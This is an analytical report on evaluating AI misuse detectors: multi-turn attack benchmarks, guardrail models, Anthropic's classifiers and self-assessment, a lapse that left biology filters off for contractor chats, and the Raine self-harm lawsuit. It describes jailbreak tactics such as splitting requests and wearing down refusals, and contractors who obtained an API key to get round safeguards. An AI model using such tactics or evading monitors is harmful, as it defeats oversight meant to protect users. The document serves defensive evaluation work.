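The team built a fairer test, CRA-Bench, with 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and half are harmless conversations on matching topics. The harmful ones use three types of attack: splitting a request into pieces, applying pressure to wear down refusals, and gathering small facts that add up to a profile of someone. Counting turns can't separate harmful conversations from harmless ones because they are all the same length.

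On the 240 test conversations, the weighted sum's AUROC was 0.598. At the threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. AUROC varied widely by attack type, from 0.985 for split requests and 1.000 for pressure to 0.159 for profiles. The harmless counterparts of the profile attacks were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks used invented names, which the name-recognition software found less often. The disclosure signal therefore tended to rate the harmless conversations as riskier than the profile attacks.

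The default weights don't explain the poor result. On a later version of CRA-Bench with five types of attack, the best weights found by searching raised AUROC from 0.523 to 0.784. They gave drift 0, disclosures 0.05 and refusals 0.95, so nearly all the weight fell on the keyword method that had failed its check.

CRA-Net replaces the weighted sum with a recurrent network, like DeepContext's but far smaller. For each turn, it receives eight numbers instead of the text: the three signals, the reply's length, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned names, a refusal probability and a moderation score. To keep CRA-Net from relying on conversation length, a second network predicts the turn number from CRA-Net's memory, and training rewards CRA-Net when that prediction is wrong. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.993, and it flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations at the threshold set for 90% recall.

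Mishra and colleagues suspected that CRA-Net had memorised the 75 handwritten templates used to generate the conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template and regenerated the conversations with the same topics, attacks and length. CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829, and it now flagged 42.5% of harmless conversations. For split requests, its AUROC was 0.417, which is worse than guessing.

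A network that receives only numbers can still memorise templates, because the same sentence tends to produce the same drift and reply length. One user message appeared 200 times in the original benchmark, while the most common message in the paraphrased version appeared 36 times. The score of a CRA-Net version that used drift without the disclosure and refusal signals fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.729.

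Removing the penalty for relying on length lowered AUROC from 0.993 to 0.881 on the original benchmark but raised it from 0.829 to 0.931 on the paraphrased one. These results are puzzling because every conversation in both versions of the benchmark has eight turns, which leaves no length shortcut for the penalty to suppress. Chance in training may therefore explain much of any difference of about 0.1 between versions of CRA-Net.

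Mishra and colleagues recommend another version, CRA-Net DA, whose training also discourages it from telling the attack types apart. Its overall AUROC was 0.919 on both benchmarks, which they take as a sign that it no longer depends on wording. However, its AUROC for split requests rose from 0.534 on one benchmark to 0.735 on the other, while its AUROC for the other attack types fell slightly. The overall AUROC stayed the same partly because these changes offset each other.

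CRA-Net also lacks the weighted sum's main advantage, which is that a reviewer can see how much each signal contributed to the score. The proposed software would list those contributions in a short note attached to each flag. With CRA-Net, a reviewer has to rely on a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered.

### Attack types left out of training

Real attackers may use attacks that the training data doesn't contain. To test for this, Mishra and colleagues left one attack type out of training and then tested CRA-Net on it. They later added two attack types, one based on role-play and one that surrounds the harmful request with unrelated talk. The table gives AUROC for the type left out of training.

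| Missing attack type | Original templates, two types in training | Paraphrased, two types in training | Paraphrased, four types in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split request | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Pressure | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Profile | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Role-play | – | – | 0.745 |
| Unrelated talk | – | – | 0.636 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means every harmless conversation scored above every attack. Inverting the score would fix that case but ruin the result for pressure, and an operator facing a new attack wouldn't know whether a high or low score indicated an attack.

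Training on four attack types instead of two raised the average from 0.384 to 0.628. Discouraging the network from telling attack types apart added little, with an average of 0.647. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not claim that CRA-Net works on unfamiliar attacks.

The same weakness appears, in milder form, in detectors of single prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn.

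Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. Fomin found that a classifier could name the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, including the kind of training used for CRA-Net DA, did not close the gap. A vendor's AUROC on a random split of its own data is therefore a poor guide to how the product will handle a new kind of attack.

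### A threshold that did not carry over

Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net only on the synthetic conversations in CRA-Bench, then tested it on the 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. AUROC was 0.919. They present this as success on attacks written by people, but GPT-4 wrote most of the CoSafe dialogues, and Yu and colleagues improved prompts by hand only where GPT-4's safeguards had interfered. The attacks and the harmless chats also come from different sources, so CRA-Net may have benefited from incidental differences, such as reply length.

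Whatever the source of the high AUROC, the threshold didn't work on the new conversations. It was meant to catch 90% of attacks and did roughly that on CRA-Bench, but here it caught 20.7%, or about 155 of 750, and flagged 1.8% of harmless conversations. The scores still ranked attacks above harmless conversations well, but the attacks scored lower than on CRA-Bench. Catching 90% of them would have required a lower threshold, which would have flagged 16.2% of harmless conversations.

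Neither threshold works well for the million sessions used earlier, of which 1,000 are harmful. The original threshold would yield 207 correct flags and about 18,000 false ones, for 1.1% precision. The lower threshold would yield 900 correct flags and about 162,000 false ones, for 0.6% precision.

The threshold can also produce false positives. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of attacks on the five-type benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 80% of 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations of 2 to 16 turns, and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. The session score is the highest score at any turn, so longer conversations have more chances to cross a threshold.

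### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Mishra and colleagues conclude that operators should cap the false positive rate, as Subramanian and colleagues did, using a large sample of ordinary conversations from outside the benchmark. With 1,000 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, for example, the operator sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, then measures how many known attacks it catches. This is practical because operators have plenty of ordinary conversations and few attacks.

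With a limit of 1%, CRA-Net caught 64.0% of the attacks in the benchmark. CRA-Net DA caught all of them and flagged no harmless conversations, which Mishra and colleagues present as their main result. That is hard to believe, because CRA-Net DA reportedly caught 90% of the test attacks at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492. Raising a threshold cannot catch more attacks if the scores are the same.

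If the figures are correct, all 1,000 harmless conversations scored between 0.476 and 0.492. A shift of 0.016 in the scores, which a routine software update might cause, would raise the false positive rate from 0% to 100%. The threshold was also set on the same 1,000 conversations used to measure its false positives.

Other figures in the paper conflict as well. With thresholds from the original CRA-Bench, CRA-Net DA flagged no harmless ShareGPT conversations according to the text, but 60% according to a table. The same table lists no false positives for the weighted sum at a threshold of 0.994, which is also CRA-Net's threshold and is probably a copying error. A conversation that has moved to an unrelated topic gets only 0.175 from drift, so the weighted sum can hardly exceed 0.83 and would flag no conversations, harmful or harmless, at 0.994.

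The method depends on how closely the harmless sample resembles the operator's traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors that judge single prompts from a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a tidy set of written instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered this to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

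The detectors caught few attacks at the corrected thresholds. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for one kind of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks. On another language model, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for that kind of attack and caught 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4%, but it would have caught all of them at a rate of 7.6%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each kind of attack at a stated false positive rate.

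A threshold can also fail when only the tasks change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless cases. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

An operator should therefore take the sample from its own logs and repeat the process whenever its users, its assistant or the classifier changes. The logs will contain some undetected attacks. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful and the limit on false positives is 1%, these attacks have little effect on the threshold. At a limit of 0.09%, the rate at which half the flags in the earlier example would be correct, the attacks outnumber the permitted false positives. A good classifier would give the attacks the highest scores, so the threshold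 would fall among them. Someone has to read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones before choosing a threshold that strict.

### Guardrail models: nearly perfect or nearly useless

Guardrail models that read the whole transcript beat CRA-Net on CRA-Bench, but such models did badly in the test that Albrethsen and colleagues designed for DeepContext. The table shows the main results side by side.

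| Model | Parameters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, five attack types | AUROC 0.996 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, five attack types | AUROC 0.992 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats | AUROC 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats | AUROC 0.997 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | DeepContext's test | F1 0.42 |
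| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | DeepContext's test | F1 0.51 |

The models that did badly are much larger, so size can't explain the difference. The small Llama Guard is from an older generation than the large one, which should also have made it do worse.

This is partly due to the test data. In CRA-Bench, a split request ends with the user asking the assistant to put the pieces together, which reveals the user's goal to any model that reads the full transcript. *ObjexMT* (2025), which tested whether models can infer an attacker's goal from a transcript, supports this. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points between conversations of one or two user turns and those of five or six. It then recovered by about 20 points in conversations of seven turns or more, where attackers often restate what they want. CRA-Bench conversations all fall in this last range, with eight user turns each.

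DeepContext's test is more varied, with attacks from six collections. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 0.996 to 0.695 between two tests in the same paper, which shows how much the data alone can affect results.

The rest may come from the metric, because F1 depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. Qwen3Guard's recall of 36% and false positive rate of 1.8% in DeepContext's test would allow an AUROC of up to 0.988, if nearly all the attacks it missed scored just below the threshold. Its low F1 and near-perfect AUROC are therefore compatible, and Sadhu and colleagues raised its F1 substantially by changing only the threshold. Albrethsen and colleagues did not publish AUROC, so it is unknown whether a lower threshold would have done the same in their test.

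At least one of the published figures for Qwen3Guard is also wrong. On the CoSafe attacks, Mishra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 and a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall. An AUROC that high allows a false positive rate of at most a few per cent at that recall.

Mishra and colleagues accept that Qwen3Guard ranks conversations better than CRA-Net, but they recommend CRA-Net where a full-transcript model would be too slow. Their timings don't support that recommendation. On an eight-turn conversation, Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read the whole transcript, while computing the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. At 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the software reprocesses the conversation so far at every turn. They report about 1.2 seconds per session for Qwen3Guard, but the table they cite has no timing for that model.

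Cost is also a weak reason to avoid GPT-4o-mini, which costs an estimated $0.0003 per session, or $300 for a million sessions. Privacy is a better reason, but running an open guardrail model on the operator's own servers solves that problem. The operator can also run that model after every turn to score the conversation.

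## Anthropic's classifiers and self-assessment on live traffic

An operator that runs a guardrail model over the whole transcript after every turn processes each conversation twice, once to answer it and once to judge it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has avoided most of this duplication by having Claude, its chatbot, write a short hidden verdict straight after each reply, a method it calls self-assessment. This runs alongside separate classifiers that Anthropic has been developing since 2025. Both have been used on real traffic as well as in tests. One failure on real traffic, which no benchmark would have caught, was a software setting that for eleven months kept the biology classifiers from running on about 133 million exchanges with contractors.

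### From separate checks to one check of the exchange

Anthropic's first system, Constitutional Classifiers, dates from early 2025. Its "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about which content Claude may receive or produce. Researchers generated artificial examples from the rules and trained two classifiers on them, one for users' prompts and one for Claude's replies. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on a version of Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by less than 1%, and computing costs by nearly 24%.

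A classifier that reads only the reply or only the latest message lacks context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents the successor system, which uses an exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

Reading more text takes more computation, so the new system screens all traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, an explainer from the United Nations University, reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious. Only those exchanges go to a larger external classifier, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe's score and 45% to the external classifier's.

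The combined system uses a fortieth as much compute as the team's baseline exchange classifier. Sending only 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier would cut compute by a factor of about 18, so the rest of the saving presumably comes from making that classifier smaller. The baseline is not the 2025 system, so dividing that system's 24% by 40 would not give the right figure for the new one. The design also limits recall, however good the external classifier is, because that classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe clears.

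On live traffic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. If that is a rate per exchange, it matches the one calculated earlier for keeping false alarms to 1% of 20-turn sessions. The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be lower. But it is an average over all traffic, and a virologist would probably get far more refusals.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. By this standard, the safeguard would still succeed if an attack got seven full answers. That is reasonable for weapons, where an attacker needs every step, but a clinic's assistant can harm a patient with one bad answer. Hours of human testing are also becoming a weaker measure of a safeguard's strength, since Anthropic reports that an automated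 tester matched or beat the best human result against its biological weapons classifiers in all 24 comparisons, in a day or two rather than the weeks or months people had taken.

### "What is protein?"

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a wider set of classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. This is sensible for a classifier that makes many mistakes, because harmless users flagged by mistake still get an answer.

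The classifiers made many mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal response soon afterwards. The 0.05% from January is therefore weak evidence about Fable 5 at launch, when the classifiers covered more subjects.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to spell out benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. After retraining, the company checked that the classifier still responded to harmful and dual-use research. An operator with no machine-learning staff could also rewrite its rules and ask experts for comments, because a biologist can read a plain-language rule and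 see that it forbids too much.

Better rules would not settle every case. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports that the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. The work might have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and the proposed site was a military research institute. The text did not include the facts about the institute needed to tell whether the block was a true or a false positive.

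### A verdict from the model that replied

Real-time classifiers cover a few subjects in which a single answer could do great damage. Self-assessment covers far more kinds of misuse and runs after the reply. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the procedure. When Claude has finished replying, the system adds a short instruction along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a compact assessment containing:

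- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and of what kind
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment

The user does not see any of this, and it does not become part of the conversation that Claude reads at the next turn.

The procedure adds little computation because a language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed, in what engineers call the KV cache, so it does not have to start again with each new word. At the end of a reply the whole conversation is already in the cache, and the model only has to read the instruction and write the verdict. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo puts this at about ten tokens and less than 2% extra computing. Ten tokens leave little room for a sentence of explanation, so the figure is presumably an average over traffic in which Claude usually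 has nothing to report.

The table sets the three systems side by side.

| System | What it judges | What follows a flag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Prompt and reply, separately | Block | Nearly 24% extra computing |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) | Reply with its conversation | Block | One-fortieth of a baseline exchange classifier |
| Self-assessment (2026) | Whole conversation | Human review | Under 2% extra computing |

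Overhead drops from 24% to 2%, but the system with 24% overhead blocked harmful replies before users could read them, which self-assessment does not do. It is fairer to compare self-assessment with other ways of scoring a whole session. Self-assessment gives the judge the full transcript without the tenfold cost in the AWS pricing example.

An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware could copy the method, but it would need a good model. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a test of four model sizes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The models a hospital can afford to run are likely nearer the small end.

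### How Anthropic trained the assessor

In the first of two training stages, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, used the full safety rules to write assessments for Claude to imitate. The examples necessarily contained harmful requests. To avoid teaching Claude to produce more of them, the researchers trained it only to predict the assessment at the end, not the rest of the conversation.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The reward for each of Claude's assessments had six parts: whether the format was valid, whether the verdict on harm was right, whether the category was right, whether the subcategory was right, whether Claude had correctly recorded a refusal, and how close its priority score came to the teacher's.

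To test whether Claude had learned more than a list of known harms, the team removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data. Claude still caught about 90% of those cases, though 凤凰网 reports a range of 80% to over 90% for fraud. Mishra and colleagues' CRA-Net did worse than guessing on some attack types left out of its training. The difference arises because CRA-Net received only eight numbers per turn, while Claude's earlier training had included text about fraud. The experiment shows that Claude can apply general knowledge to a kind of harm missing from its examples. A kind of harm that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

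### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations the share was 94%, and the false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement between two classifiers, and the stronger one also makes mistakes, though reports often shorten the result to "catches 78% of harmful conversations".

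How much those mistakes matter depends on the base rate. The million sessions used earlier include 1,000 harmful ones. If the stronger classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it produces 999 false flags, so more than half of its 1,899 flags are wrong. A flawless detector would flag only the 1,000 harmful sessions. Measured against the stronger classifier, it would score 47%, because it would match 900 of the 1,899 flags, and the 100 harmful sessions the classifier missed would count as false positives. A detector that copied 78% of the classifier's correct flags and 78% of its wrong ones would score 78% while catching 702 of the 1,000 harmful sessions.

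The published 78% could therefore be too low or too high. It is too low if the stronger classifier was wrong in many of the disagreements. It is too high if the two models share blind spots, because harm that neither recognises cannot lower the score. Shared blind spots are likely, since Claude learned to write assessments from another Claude model and earned part of its reward for matching that model's priority scores. If the stronger classifier in the test was that model or a close relative, part of the 78% measures how well Claude imitates the model it learned from.

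The 94% figure is probably more reliable, because severe cases tend to be clearer and people agree on them more often. But the stronger classifier also decided which cases were high priority, so a conversation whose danger it underestimated would not be in that group.

Anthropic's use of a model as the reference is understandable, because finding missed cases by random human review takes so long. In the example, the 100 harmful sessions that the stronger classifier missed are among about 998,000 that it passed, so a person reading those at random would find one in roughly every 10,000 transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, that is over 800 hours per case. It would take less time to have people label samples from the places where errors concentrate, such as conversations that only one of the two classifiers flagged. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports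 that the company's advice to others on safety tests, published in November 2026, includes validating AI-based grading against human experts. That advice also applies to the 78% figure.

The cases found on live traffic are a different and better kind of evidence, because they don't depend on the stronger classifier. Self-assessment turned up more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. In September it led the company to a group using Claude Code, a programming tool, to automate romance scams. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. These cases show that self-assessment adds to other methods, but they can't establish its detection rate because nobody knows how many similar cases it missed.

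### Flags grouped by customer

A false positive rate of 1% would normally overwhelm reviewers with false flags, so Anthropic's system groups each day's flags by organisation overnight and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

Grouping flags by account works well against people who misuse a service repeatedly. Under a rule of three flags in a day, a harmless account with 20 conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of collecting at least three false flags, if errors are independent. A fraudster with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. Even the smallest model in the size test, with 16% recall, would flag at least three of those conversations about 64% of the time.

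The rule needs to be adjusted for traffic, because a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags. A toxicology service would also reach three flags quickly, because its false flags would cluster. Grouping flags doesn't help with a user who has one dangerous conversation and never returns, which is the case a clinic or crisis service worries about most. Such a service would have to act on a single flag, with a false positive rate far below 1%.

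### Asking the model to judge itself

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the same model replies and judges, but this is also the main objection to it. If a user has talked Claude into something, the same Claude has to recognise its own mistake. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small moderation models lack the depth to follow a subtle conversation but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

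The argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic trained Claude specifically to judge whether a finished conversation was harmful, which is a separate task from deciding how to help a user. How much independence this restores has to be measured. In Anthropic's attack test, 79% of attacks got through with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with a separate real-time blocker.

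Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment as passive monitoring of a large portion of Claude's global traffic. Anthropic still relies on its existing real-time safeguards to stop harmful activity. O'Shei recommends that companies also combine monitoring with real-time safeguards, and adds that a provider's internal check does not give their compliance staff independent verification. For example, a hospital with an assistant built on Claude could not count on hearing in time if Anthropic's reviewers learned that a patient was in danger, so it would still need a classifier that sends flags to its own staff.

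### Eleven months with the biology classifiers off

All the rates so far describe conversations that a classifier received. In May 2025 Anthropic released the first models with its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argued that these protections met the company's own standard. From then until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

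Anthropic disclosed in its risk report of 14 August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* examines in detail. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic concedes in the report that a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

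The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flags on this traffic were neither recorded nor reviewed. If logging had stayed on, someone might have noticed a stream of biology flags from a platform where nothing was ever blocked. Instead, no flags appeared, just as if no contractor had broken the rules.

A better classifier would not have helped, because a classifier can't catch harm in traffic it never receives. Vendors' recall figures likewise apply only to the traffic their classifiers receive. If self-assessment caught 78% of the harmful conversations it checked but ran on only 80% of traffic, it would catch about 62% overall. The simplest protection is to send a known harmful test message through every route into the system each day, including internal tools and contractors' accounts, and raise an alarm if any message isn't flagged.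 The nightly test messages recommended earlier for detecting changes in a vendor's model would also do this if they were sent through every route.

In a second incident on the platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's API and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, running without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

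### What the later scan can establish

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message that people had sent during the affected period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
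- 62 remained.

Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse and only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence against sustained misuse. If the scan had an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful conversation, a contractor who had five would have only a 3% chance of escaping detection, compared with 50% for someone who had one.

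The scan's true recall is unknown. It flagged about one transcript for every 110,000 exchanges, whereas a classifier with a 1% false positive rate on each exchange would have produced about 1.3 million flags. Sonnet 5 was evidently applying a strict cut-off, and strict cut-offs usually lower recall, as ShieldGemma's default threshold did. Anthropic could estimate how many conversations the scan missed by comparing the 378 with the number of red-teaming conversations that actually sought dangerous biology. That estimate could be too low, because red-teamers may ask more openly than a real attacker would.

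The scan also covered what people wrote, but much of the harm is in the model's answers. An innocent-looking follow-up question can draw out a dangerous reply, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates the two together.

Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts is harder to justify than setting aside those from Anthropic's staff, because the risk report itself suggests that a threat actor could have got a red-teaming job. Checking 30 of the 378 transcripts and finding nothing wrong is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 bad ones in the whole group. Reading all 378 would remove that uncertainty, but a spy working as a tester would type much the same questions as any other tester. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the transcript, such as who the person was and whether the questions fitted the assignment.

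Anthropic's risk report says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems the company has not found. It also corrects the previous report, from February, which had not treated the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low, rather than the "very low" it originally published.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the August report moderately good news overall, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. He reasoned that mistakes at least this bad were to be expected and that the company had no obligation to disclose them. That seems right, and it makes comparison with competitors tricky. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but a company that never checked its contractors' platforms would also have nothing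 to publish. Outside auditors could settle some of this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

### Conversations that Anthropic does not keep

Anthropic could look back over eleven months only because it had kept the text. Many business customers insist on zero data retention, and the company has since relaxed the 30-day retention rule it introduced for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces an arrangement that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. More than 100 customers, including healthcare and financial companies, helped design it, and it was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026.

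Anthropic argues for retaining some data because serious misuse can come from inside a trusted customer's account. Some attempts it had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Without retention, self-assessment could still flag such a conversation while the text is in memory, but a reviewer who receives only "fraud, high priority" and a one-sentence explanation cannot check whether the flag is right.

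Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new storage is ready. If a setting silently turned off the classifiers on their traffic, Anthropic would have no transcripts to scan afterwards.

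## Self-harm conversations: the Raine complaint and a clinical audit of chatbots

Anthropic groups flags by account to find customers who misuse Claude. The same method could find users who are a danger to themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their lawsuit rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI had such flags on Adam for months and never acted on them. Their filings describe in unusual detail how risk scores might behave over months of one person's conversations, but they give only one side's account, which remains unproven.

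### What the Raines allege about the scores

The family's lawyers, among them Jay Edelson, write that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and uploaded image probability scores for self-harm, violence and other categories. News reports in August 2025 quoted their counts, and the lawyers repeated them in the *First Amended Complaint*:

- The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm.
- Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
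- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The other 196 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag must have been no higher than that. An operator who acted only on scores above 90% would have acted 23 times.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations. They point out that OpenAI was able to block requests when it chose to, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and declined to draw a public figure for Adam. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care". If that is right, a more accurate classifier might have changed little, because a score triggers only the action the operator's policy assigns to it.

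The source of the scores is unclear. The lawyers present them as OpenAI's own real-time records, but plaintiffs rarely have a company's internal logs when they file. The lawyers also attribute one score to the moderation API, which outside developers can use. They may have run the family's copy of the chats through that API after Adam's death. In that case, the counts would show what OpenAI could have flagged, but not what its systems did flag at the time.

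### Why 377 flags are not a user score

Each flag applies to one message. Scoring a session or a person requires choosing a rule for combining the flags, and the obvious rules would have given very different results for Adam.

The lawyers write that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, the 20 flags a week in April came from about 2,100 messages, or roughly 1 in 100. At 36 messages a day, the same share would produce about 2.5 flags a week, close to the lawyers' figure for December. The share of flagged messages may therefore have hardly changed while the number of flags rose about eightfold. In that case, a score that averaged over messages would have hidden the steep rise that a count of flags would have shown.

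Counting has the same fault as grouping flags by account. With a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user who sends 2,100 messages a week would get about 21 false flags, as many as Adam got. A better rule compares the count with the number of false flags to expect at that volume. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the arithmetic looks like this, if errors are independent:

- In April, 2,100 messages would produce about two false flags a week. Twenty would be almost impossible by chance.
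- In December, 36 messages a day would produce about 0.25 false flags a week. One harmless user in 460 would reach three by chance, or more than 2,000 people a week among a million users.

On these assumptions, the count was ambiguous in December and clear by April. Even the April count would show only that the user often wrote about suicide, which a novelist with a suicidal character or a volunteer training for a helpline would also do.

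The scores left out most of the facts that distinguished Adam from the novelist. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". He had sent photographs of his injuries in March and April. A photograph he sent in the hours before his death may have been the most urgent message in the record, but it scored 0% for self-harm. A classifier that receives a single picture cannot take into account the months of flagged messages that came before it.

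The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and that this would have revealed "textbook warning signs". Those signs are easy to recognise in a single transcript when the outcome is known. A rule that would have flagged Adam would also flag other people, and nobody can work out how many from his case alone.

### OpenAI's reply

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) adds that these messages pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people.

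OpenAI also listed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that Edelson called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using the chatbot in the way it was programmed to act. Whatever its legal merit, the misuse defence does not help to justify the safeguards, because crisis safeguards exist for people who bring up suicide.

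The 100 referrals are a more serious point. If the figure is right, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and responded as most safety guidance advises. But even if each referral followed a different flagged message, they would cover only about a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. And if a person has seen a helpline number 100 times and still writes about suicide every day, seeing it again is unlikely to help. A score that accumulated over the months could have triggered a different response, such as involving a person.

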